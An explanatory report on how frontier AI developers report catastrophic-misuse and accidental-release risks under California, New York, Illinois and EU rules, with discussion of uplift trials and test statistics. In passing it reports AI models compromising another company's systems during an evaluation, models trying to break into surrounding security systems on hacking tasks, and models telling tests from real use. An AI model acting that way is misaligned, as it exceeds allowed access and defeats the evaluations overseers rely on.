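# How AI developers should report catastrophic-misuse and accidental-release risks

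## What developers report, and the risks the reports cover

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They test those models for dangerous capabilities, which are abilities that could materially contribute to mass harm, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon or carrying out a major cyberattack. Governments and the public depend heavily on what the developers then report. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) argued that such reporting makes people aware of the risks, pushes developers towards better safety practice, and lets policymakers see enough of the technology to act.

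The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), for example, counts harm as catastrophic if a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. It excludes the risk from information that anyone could find in much the same form without an AI model. Assessors therefore care about uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful task with a model than with the other tools they have.

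### Misuse, accident and theft

Catastrophic misuse means deliberately using a model to cause mass death or very large damage. The signs that developers see are often ambiguous. In September 2026 Anthropic published a 154-page report on abuse of its services. According to 444's *Maga az Anthropic adott ki közleményt* (2026), a Hungarian news account, five of the report's case studies concerned scientists doing biological research who had bypassed controls blocking users from unsupported regions and tried to hide the real purpose of their work. One used Claude, Anthropic's model, to draft a proposal for a state-backed project on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that can cause severe pain and fever for months. Such research can lead to a vaccine or to a weapon. Anthropic found the case especially worrying because a military research institute was to carry out the study. The company banned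 the accounts but did not name the institutes or the countries because it was not sure what the researchers intended.

Accidental release means that an error lets a dangerous capability leave the developer's control or reach users without the intended safeguards. Anthropic provides an example of this too. It screens conversations with classifiers, which are separate programs that look for signs of work on biological weapons. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that for 11 months these classifiers did not run on conversations with contractors whose feedback the company used to evaluate its models. About 50,000 people took part between May 2025 and April 2026, according to *La IA que preocupa a sus propios creadores*, a report by the Argentine news outlet San Juan 8. When Anthropic later reviewed the conversations, it flagged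 1,197. Its staff read the flagged conversations that came from outside the company and were not tests of its defences, and found no clearly concerning use that would have given anyone a significant advantage towards a chemical or biological threat. That finding depends on the company's search of its own records. Anthropic still raised its estimate of the risk, because a protection it had counted as active had been off for months.

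Both cases involved much the same capability, knowledgeable help with biology. Safeguards are meant to keep that help from people who might abuse it, but they can fail in two ways. A determined user can defeat them, or the developer can leave them off by mistake, so that a malicious user doesn't need to defeat them. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) recorded in the *International AI Safety Report* that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The case for releasing such a model depends on safeguards that withstand attack and are running wherever people use it, and a report that covered only resistance to attack would have missed the contractor traffic.

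An accident can happen without a malicious user. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) recounts that in the summer of 2026 OpenAI ran a security evaluation with too few safeguards, and its models compromised another AI company's systems. Other developers then looked for similar incidents and found some of their own.

Theft of model weights lies between misuse and accident, because the thief acts deliberately but the developer did not intend to release the model. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer. The developer cannot ban accounts or screen conversations on a stolen copy. Kolt and colleagues therefore asked for complete incident reports on outside breaches and on leaks by insiders or third parties. Publishing weights on purpose is not accidental release, even though it may spread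 the same capability.

### Five documents

Five kinds of document carry most of the reporting on these risks. They differ in their readers as much as in their contents.

| Document | Who writes it | Who reads it | Decision it serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | The developer, with periodic updates | Its own staff, regulators, the public | When a model is too dangerous to develop further or release without more safeguards |
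| System card | The developer, for each new model | Customers, researchers, regulators, the public | Whether to release the model, and whether others should rely on it |
| Periodic risk report | The developer, for all the models it covers at a given date | Company leaders, outside reviewers, the public | Whether the safeguards in place still suffice |
| Summary of internal-use risk | A large developer | State officials, in confidence | Whether to prepare for, or ask about, a model that outsiders may not have seen |
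| Incident report | The developer; in California, members of the public may also file | A designated authority | Whether the authorities need to act, and how |

A frontier AI framework is a developer's published set of rules for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. It usually centers on capability thresholds, each tied to safeguards that must be in place once a model reaches it. For instance, OpenAI's framework rates a model "High" for biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, and bars its release until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found capability thresholds in nine of twelve published frameworks, conditions for halting a release in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight.

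Those counts show that the clauses exist, but little about how strictly they bind developers. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the frameworks of twelve developers and found commitments so vague that an outsider could hardly predict what a company would do, or tell afterwards whether it had met them. A company that adopted every leading practice of its peers would have scored 54 per cent, three times the median. Companies therefore scored low partly because they lacked practices that at least one competitor had already shown to be feasible.

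A system card describes a model's tests, risks and safeguards. In California, it can also serve as the transparency report that the law requires. Developers usually publish it on the day of release, so outside readers see it too late to influence the release. They can only decide whether to use the model, study it or challenge the developer's account. Readers also need to be more cautious about the test results than they once did. Bengio and colleagues warned that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before release.

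A periodic risk report covers several models and can include unreleased ones. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, is a long example with a redacted public version. To assess the danger that a model might work against its developer, Anthropic argues from numbered claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and then lists limitations. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment. The main advantage of this format is that the developer repeats it. Anthropic gave a verdict on its biological safeguards in February and had to lower it in August because of the missing classifiers. Outsiders can also test the reasoning. According to a heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, from thezvi's newsletter, METR questioned the risk report's method but agreed that the risk was low.

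Internal use is when a developer runs a model for its own work, often before any release. The model's dangerous capabilities already exist at that stage, and its weights could be stolen. California has large developers send summaries of their risk assessments for internal use to its Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), through a confidential portal on the agency's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Legislators first intended such assessments to be public, but a California Assembly analysis lists their removal from public disclosure among the changes to the bill. Secrecy may let developers write more frankly, but it also prevents independent researchers from comparing the summaries with what later happens, so the summaries' value depends on the expertise of the officials who read them.

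The incident report is the only one of the five triggered by a particular event. California initially requires only the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short, plain description, and whether the event arose from internal use. Officials can use such a brief report if it arrives early, but a framework or risk report is of little use without detail.

### Sharing, reporting and response

Incident reporting is easily confused with information sharing and incident response. The Frontier Model Forum's issue brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) distinguishes the three by timing, direction and purpose. Developers, researchers and governments share information with one another continuously, so that all of them can learn and prevent harm. Incident reporting follows a specific event, within a set period, and normally goes one way,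 from a company to an authority that oversees it. Incident response begins as soon as someone identifies the incident and aims to contain and repair the damage. Who communicates with whom during the response depends on the case.

Suppose a thief copies a model's weights. Response means that the developer's security staff close the breach and try to trace the copy. Reporting means that the company notifies the designated authority. Sharing means that its engineers tell their counterparts at other companies how the thief got in, and hear about attempts on those companies. The Forum's strongest warning is that reporting does not ensure a response, because notifying an authority does not give it the people or procedures to act.

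The Forum is an industry body made up of Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Since March 2025, its members have had a voluntary agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. Several of the Forum's recommendations would lighten its members' legal duties. It wants narrow definitions of a reportable incident, deadlines that leave time for thorough analysis, and voluntary channels for most near misses, which are events that could have caused serious harm but did not. But its argument has some force, because broad definitions can overwhelm an authority with trivial reports, and engineers will say less to one another if every candid remark may trigger a legal filing.

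Kolt and colleagues, several of whom worked at Google DeepMind, instead listed near misses among the incidents that developers should report to governments, other developers and independent experts. To address the fear of liability, they proposed safe harbours, legal provisions that protect a company from being penalised for what it discloses. Anthropic found no harm in the contractor traffic episode, so under the Forum's approach it would probably have belonged in a voluntary channel that the public cannot see. The episode became public through a periodic risk report. Such reports fit none of the Forum's three categories, because no single event triggers them and nobody sends anything back.

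### From voluntary frameworks to law

Reporting began as a voluntary practice. METR introduced the idea of a frontier safety policy in 2023, Anthropic published one that September, and the UK government, in *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, encouraged other developers to publish theirs before the summit it hosted in November. In April 2024, Kolt and colleagues pointed out that existing databases of AI incidents covered tangible harms from deployed systems but not anticipated risks or near misses. They proposed that developers report both, voluntarily at first and later under regulation. A month later, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies made the pledges reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They pledged to publish a safety framework, set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its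 risk below those thresholds. They also pledged to share what they could not publish with trusted bodies, including their home governments. Four more companies joined later, and by December 2025 METR counted twelve published frameworks.

Lawmakers then made part of this practice mandatory. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 but signed Senate Bill 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). One reason the California Legislature gave for the law was that not all developers were voluntarily reporting consistently or fully enough. According to *Trust but Verify* (2026), by Ziosi, Scott Singer and others for the Carnegie Endowment, the state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it because they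 hold most of the expertise, while public bodies gain the means to check their claims. New York and Illinois have since enacted their own laws on frameworks and incident reporting, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's, and the European Union has a code of practice under its AI Act. In November 2026 a panel that Newsom had convened recommended going further, with a 48-hour deadline for reporting critical incidents, licensed independent auditors, and a power for state officials to order an emergency shutdown. Legislators could introduce bills on these proposals from 7 December, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

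## Which routine reports the law requires

Frontier developers must make several reports on a schedule, whether or not anything has gone wrong. California has required them since 1 January 2026. New York's law and parts of Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027. In the European Union, the AI Act already binds developers, and a code of practice sets out reports they can use to show that they comply.

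### Who has to report

The three states use the same two tests, computing power and revenue. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Under the act's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), this total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts to train such a model, so its duties can begin months before a release. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

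Most of the duties apply only to large developers. A smaller developer must publish a basic report with each new model and report critical safety incidents, but it doesn't need a framework or have to send summaries of internal-use risk. California's penalty clause doesn't apply to it either. A small company could still train an equally dangerous model, and the legislature acknowledged in the act's findings that it might need to pass further laws for such companies.

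New York originally defined large developers by computing power. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad duties that weren't specific enough, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and in March 2026 she signed amendments that brought the bill into line with California's law. The amendments adopted the revenue test and cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains.

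A company can usually tell in advance whether it will cross these thresholds. But computing power is only a rough guide to danger, because better training methods can produce the same capability with fewer operations. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must advise on whether to update the definitions.

### What counts as a catastrophic risk

The three state laws share one definition of catastrophic risk, so California's thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage apply in all of them. The definition covers any foreseeable and material risk that a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident on that scale. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of these things:

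- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information that is available elsewhere, lawful activity by the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as property damage.

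The condition about human oversight leaves a gap in the legal definition. Suppose a criminal group directs a model step by step as it writes malicious software, and the software then does $2 billion of damage to hospital systems. This is plainly catastrophic misuse, but it would probably fall outside the definition because the model was supervised throughout, gave no help with a listed weapon, and did not evade anyone's control. The same damage would count if the group had let the model run the attack by itself. A developer can and should cover both cases in its framework, but a framework that addressed only the legal definition could omit the supervised attack.

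Because the law includes the word "storage", it covers risks from weights that a developer holds but has never offered to customers, including the risk of accidental release.

### California's three scheduled reports

A large developer must publish a frontier AI framework and comply with it. The framework has to describe the developer's approach to ten matters:

1. using national and international standards and the industry's best practices;
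2. setting and assessing the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk;
3. applying safeguards on the basis of those assessments;
4. reviewing the assessments and safeguards before it deploys a model or uses it extensively inside the company;
5. using third parties to assess the risks and the safeguards;
6. updating the framework, and deciding when a changed model needs a new transparency report;
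7. securing unreleased weights against modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders;
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. making sure, through internal governance, that staff carry out these processes;
10. assessing and managing the risk from internal use, including a model getting around the company's oversight.

California therefore prescribes the topics but leaves the substance, including thresholds and safeguards, to each developer. The state can penalise a developer for breaking its published commitments, which encourages vague commitments because it is harder to show that a company has broken them. Before the law took effect, outside graders had already found many frameworks too vague to test. Ziosi and her co-authors say that, in carrying out the law, California still has to decide, among other things, how detailed frameworks should be.

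Developers must review their frameworks at least once a year. If they make a material change, they have 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. A company can therefore lawfully weaken its framework if it publishes the change and gives a reason.

The transparency report is due by the time the developer deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every frontier developer must give its website, a way for people to contact it, and the model's release date, supported languages, output types, intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. Only large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the extent to which third-party evaluators took part, and the other steps they took under the framework. Giving outside testers access to a model mainly for evaluation does not count as deployment, so a developer can have a model tested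 for weeks before the report is due.

Large developers must send Cal OES confidential summaries of their assessments of internal-use risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they set and report to the office in writing. The duty covers "any assessment" of that risk, so it does not by itself require a company to make one. That requirement has to come from the company's framework, which must describe how the company assesses internal use. If the framework committed the company to an assessment only before public release, there would be little to summarise.

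A large developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a false statement, fails to report an incident, or breaks its own framework. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty. Even for a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is less than 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue, so the law relies heavily on developers wanting to avoid the embarrassment of a public lawsuit.

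### What New York and Illinois add

New York's RAISE Act, as the amending bill sets it out (New York State Senate, 2026), requires the same framework, transparency report and internal-use summary. New York requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle the ten matters, while California only requires them to describe how they approach them, a small difference in wording that could be important.

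New York also gives officials more control. The summaries go to a new office within the Department of Financial Services, which otherwise supervises banks and insurers. A developer needs the office's agreement to use a schedule other than every three months. The office can adopt regulations and consider additional reporting requirements, such as having developers send it their frameworks, so developers' duties could grow without a new statute.

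Large developers must also file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. The statement lists the company's names, addresses and main owners, and three contacts for official inquiries. Developers must renew it every two years, or sooner if the model changes ownership or the information changes materially, and must pay a share of the cost of running the scheme. The statement contains nothing about risk, but officials can use it to identify and contact the companies they oversee. A developer without a current statement faces a penalty of $1,000 a day. The maximum penalty for missing or deficient reports, or for a developer's breaches of its own framework, is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

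Illinois followed in July 2026 with Senate Bill 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. It closely mirrors the other two laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), but was the first to mandate independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Large developers must hire a third party to audit their compliance every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large developers, whichever is later. The auditor reports any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General.

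These audits will show whether a company did what it promised. But the auditor measures compliance with the act's requirements, which let developers set their own thresholds, so a company with a weak framework could pass.

In Illinois, the duty to publish a framework starts only in 2028, but the act sets no such delay for the transparency report or the internal-use summary. On its plain wording, both are due from 1 January 2027. The transparency report must summarise assessments that the developer made under its framework, so in 2027 most developers will presumably rely on the framework they already publish for California. The act also calls for machine-readable risk summaries, which would make it easier to compare companies.

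From 1 January 2027, Illinois requires a disclosure statement much like New York's, renewed every year. The engrossed bill, a version from before final passage, set a penalty of $1,000 a day for failing to file the statement. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* confirms that the other penalties in the enacted law match New York's $1 million and $3 million.

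### The European Union's Model Report

The EU's AI Act covers more models. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, which broadly means a danger of large-scale harm from the most capable models. This threshold is a tenth of the American figure, and it applies regardless of the developer's revenue. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will.

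The act then requires the developer to assess and reduce those risks. The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) offers a way to show compliance. Developers that choose not to sign the code must still meet the act's requirements and satisfy the Commission by other means.

Signatories write a framework and then a Safety and Security Model Report for each model. They send the report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose AI, by the time they put the model on the EU market. A signatory acting in good faith can take up to 15 more business days if it submits an interim report straight away.

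The Model Report must contain much more than an American transparency report. The developer describes the model and its expected uses, documents how it identified, analysed and reduced the risks, and supplies available reports from outside evaluators. It must also justify its decision to proceed, including the safety margin it allowed and the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. For each relevant test, it provides at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs, so that officials can see what the model did without relying on the developer's interpretation of the results.

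Under the code, every signatory must assess four risks: loss of control; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The code doesn't exempt cyberattacks that people supervise, so the hospital attack described above would count as cyber offence. Signatories update the report when they have reason to think their justification has weakened. They update it at least every six months for their most capable models on the EU market, with some exceptions.

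Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the act against developers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations of a model, and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. None of the three state laws gives officials a comparable power to take a model off the market because of what a report contains.

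### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six AI companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

The companies agreed to four layers of control, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. Each company will monitor its models during training and deployment for dangers in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that the models do not break into technical systems in unintended ways. An internal team will check that the controls work. An external auditor or evaluator will independently assess whether they work. An independent committee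 of the company's board will receive reports from these teams and auditors and see that the company fixes any problems.

The accord's main addition to the state laws is this line of reporting to the board. Its external assessors also check whether controls, monitoring and detection are working as intended, which is a more direct test of safety than the Illinois auditors' check of whether a company has complied with a statute. However, the reports go to the company's own directors, and the four layers don't require the company to publish them or send them to a government. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord also doesn't set up a common auditor or a single method of testing. Two companies could therefore keep their promise with very different assessments, and outsiders would have trouble telling which was more thorough. The signatories did agree to meet to develop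 common standards, and accepted that it might make sense to turn the steps into law later.

### The duties compared

| Source of the duty | Who is covered | Scheduled reports | Outside check | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Over 10^26 operations; most duties also need revenue over $500 million | Public framework; public transparency report at release; confidential internal-use summary, normally every three months | Not mandatory, but the developer must describe its use of third parties | $1 million per violation |
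| New York, RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Same as California, for models developed, deployed or operating in the state | Same as California, plus a disclosure statement every two years | Same as California | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
| Illinois, SB 315, from 1 January 2027 | Same as California | Same as California, with the framework from 2028, plus a yearly disclosure statement | Independent compliance audit every year from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
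| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Over 10^25 operations on the act's presumption; no revenue test | Notice to the Commission; framework; Model Report at release, with updates at least every six months for the most capable models | Independent external evaluators, with exceptions | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| White House accord | Six companies that signed | Reports to a committee of the company's board | External auditor or evaluator | None |

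### A worked example

A hypothetical developer had revenue of $800 million in 2026 and has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, outside New York and Illinois. It has signed the EU code. Its staff, some of them in New York and Illinois, start using the model on 1 March 2027, and the company starts selling it in California, New York, Illinois and the EU on 1 June.

It is a large frontier developer in all three states, because it is over both thresholds. It also exceeds the EU threshold twentyfold. These are its main scheduled duties:

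| When | What is due | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Within two weeks of knowing that training will pass 10^25 operations | Notice that the model meets the EU threshold | European Commission |
| Within four weeks of that notice, and at least two weeks before the EU launch | A completed EU framework, with a copy to follow within five business days | AI Office |
| From the start of training beyond the state threshold | Frontier AI framework under California law | The public, on the company's website |
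| By 1 March 2027 | The same framework under New York law | The public, on the company's website |
| By 1 March 2027 | Disclosure statements | New York's Department of Financial Services; Illinois's emergency management agency |
| About 1 June, 1 September and 1 December 2027 | Summaries of any assessments of internal-use risk | Cal OES and the New York and Illinois agencies, in confidence |
| By 1 June 2027 | Transparency report, with machine-readable risk summaries for Illinois | The public, on the company's website |
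| By 1 June 2027 | Model Report | AI Office |
| By 1 December 2027 | Updated Model Report, unless an exception applies | AI Office |
| From 1 January 2028 | Framework under Illinois law, and the first yearly audit | The public; the audit report also goes to the Illinois agency and Attorney General |

One system card can serve as the transparency report in all three states. The developer could write its EU Model Report first, since that is the most demanding document, and base the system card on it. It should also agree with New York and Illinois on one schedule for the internal-use summaries, then use that schedule in California, where it can set the dates itself.

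If the developer counts three months from the first internal use, the June dates mean that its first summary reaches state officials on the day the model goes on sale. Officials would have had no routine warning of a dangerous model during the months when only the company was using it. A developer that wanted the summary to be useful would send one before extensive internal use began, when its framework already requires a risk review.

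The company's state reporting duties depend heavily on its revenue. If it had earned $400 million, it would owe the states only the basic transparency report, with no account of catastrophic risk, and any incident reports. Its EU duties would stay the same. At $800 million in revenue, the maximum EU fine is roughly $24 million, compared with $1 million for a single violation in California.

### Federal attempts to override the states

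No federal statute had overridden these state laws by early December 2026. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a proposed statement that federal rules can override conflicting state AI laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the agency has no such authority, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

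Political pressure has had more effect on bills than on existing laws. Utah's proposed AI Transparency Act would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the White House called the bill "unfixable" in February 2026, and it failed in the state Senate.

The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July 2026, is the proposal most directly relevant to these reports. It uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. The original version would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting, which make up most of the three state laws. On 19 November Trahan released an outline of a revised version that would instead set a federal minimum and let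 more protective state laws stand. She has not released the full text. Illinois's audit requirement could then remain in force even if the federal law required no audits, but somebody would have to decide which state rules count as more protective.

The state laws already allow federal rules to substitute for some or all of their requirements. California and New York let their agencies accept an equivalent federal scheme for incident reports, but not for frameworks or transparency reports. Illinois would let a developer satisfy the whole act through a federal scheme that requires equivalent incident reports and independent audits.

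Developers should keep preparing for the January 2027 deadlines. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and Lau, Frame and colleagues expect that the states may move faster than Congress (*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. Keith reported on 2 December that Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote Utah's bill, plans to reintroduce it in the coming session (*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

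## Reporting the risk of catastrophic misuse

The misuse part of a risk report has to show how likely someone is to use the model to cause mass harm, and why the developer considers that risk acceptable. The argument has six steps, and an outsider can check it only if the developer states certain facts at each step.

| Step | What the developer should state |
|---|---|
| Attacker and route | The attacker's skill, money and aim, and the stages between the plan and the harm |
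| Where the model helps | Which stage would otherwise stop the attacker, and which other tools the attacker has |
| Tests | The exact model version, the number of trials and successes, the comparison group, and the time, tools and computing budget allowed |
| Safeguards | Which measures apply to which users, and how often they failed under attack |
| Residual risk | How likely harm remains, with a range and the assumptions that affect it most |
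| Decision | Who decided, against which threshold, and what would reverse the decision |

### Who might cause harm, and how

A criminal group with ordinary computer skills might want to shut down a hospital network for ransom. It would have to get into the network, take over one machine after another until it controlled the important systems, and avoid detection throughout. The attack could fail at any of these stages.

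A model adds the most risk at the stage that would otherwise stop the attacker. Suppose a group can already buy stolen passwords but doesn't know how to move through a network. A model that writes convincing phishing emails would add little risk, but one that moves through the network for the group could turn a failed attack into a successful one. A report should therefore say where the attacker would get stuck without the model, and why.

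The choice of attacker also determines which evidence is relevant. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 uses two categories for chemical and biological risk. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it could significantly help people make known weapons, and CB-2 capabilities if it could significantly help them make novel ones. A trial with students is relevant to the first category but shows very little about whether a model could replace a leading weapons scientist.

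The measured uplift also depends on what a developer compares its model with. A company that compares its model with a rival's similar model will find little uplift, and the rival can make the same argument, yet both models might help much more than an internet search. California's law excludes only what people can find without AI, so a comparison with internet search fits it better. A developer can publish both comparisons. It may have to leave the exact route out of the public version, but it can still describe the type of attacker, the stage and the comparison.

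### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The most direct way to measure uplift is to give some people a model, withhold it from others, and compare what they achieve. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues did this in a physical laboratory between June and August 2025 for *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together simulate the work of making a virus from its known genetic sequence.

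The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet without AI models. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group produced them. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial measured how much the models could help a novice, not how well the safeguards worked.

Four people with AI access (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent) completed the core sequence of three tasks. The first rate is 0.79 times the second, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI access cutting a novice's chance of success by about three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6.

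Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled the results from all five tasks. They estimated that AI access multiplies success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The two upper limits are the same by coincidence.) They ran this analysis after the fact, so it deserves less weight than the planned analysis, but it uses much more of the data.

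There were signs that AI helped participants make progress short of completing the work. In the group with AI, 68.8 per cent succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3 per cent in the other group, and they did so about six days sooner. More of them also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. But in the DNA assembly task, the models often gave wrong answers.

### Why the trial does not show that the models were safe

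A trial can fail to find a difference because there is none or because it has too few participants to detect one. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it. Given the rate they observed without AI, they calculated that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By the standard formula, a trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that effect.

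A developer that wants to claim "no meaningful uplift" should state before the trial the largest uplift it would tolerate, then show afterwards that the whole interval lies below that limit. Because the interval for the pooled estimate extends to 2.62, the estimate would support the claim for these models and these novices if the limit were a threefold increase, but not if it were a 1.5-fold increase.

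The trial also tested models that are now old. Participants mainly used models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and GPT-5 was available only from 7 August, about two weeks before the trial ended. Even for Opus 4, Anthropic's 2025 *System card* for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 could not rule out significant uplift with such weapons, and the company released the model under stricter safeguards. By September 2026 Anthropic was treating Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities. The trial's null result does not refute that assessment, because it came from older models.

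The participants also differed from real attackers. They worked alone, for four hours a day, and could not study the tasks at home. They had four hours of training in using AI, and 40 per cent of those with AI access never uploaded an image for a model to examine. A determined group could practise for longer and might include someone with training in biology. But the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. Hong and colleagues warned that their results may not be suitable as an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk".

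### What zero successes can rule out

Small samples are an even greater problem when no attempt succeeds. Suppose testers run a dangerous task 100 times and the model fails every time. If the trials are independent and the model's true success rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^100, which is just under 5 per cent when *p* is 3 per cent. The test therefore rules out rates above about 3 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, but not lower ones.

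A model that succeeds 1 per cent of the time would fail all 100 trials in 37 per cent of such tests. That may sound like a small danger, but 1,000 attempts at that rate would produce about ten successes. As a rule of thumb, the highest rate that a test with no successes leaves open is 3 divided by the number of trials. The exact figures are:

| Trials with no successes | Highest true rate still plausible |
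|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

This is why "we saw no successes" means little without the number of trials. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a post about the company's GPT-6 Astra model, describes a test of unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and watched whether they tried to break into the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried in 56 per cent of the tests and Astra in none. This is encouraging, but the post doesn't give the number of tests. With 20 tests, Astra's true rate could be as high as 14 per cent, while with 1,000 it would probably be below 0.3 per cent.

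The trials must also differ enough from one another. Running one prompt 100 times shows how the model responds to that prompt, but it reveals little about how the model would respond to an attacker who phrases the request differently. A report should give the number of distinct tasks as well as the total number of runs.

### Do developers overstate the biological risk?

Sceptics can make a good case that developers overstate the risk. Models outperform experts on written tests of biological knowledge, yet in Hong and colleagues' trial, novices with access to models completed no more of the core laboratory sequence than novices without it. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because people learn manual skills better from a demonstration than from text. The group with AI also lost confidence in the models' help over the weeks. Specialists and experienced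 forecasters had predicted that 27 per cent of that group would complete the core sequence, about five times the actual share. If experts overestimated the effect that much, developers' warnings might be exaggerated too.

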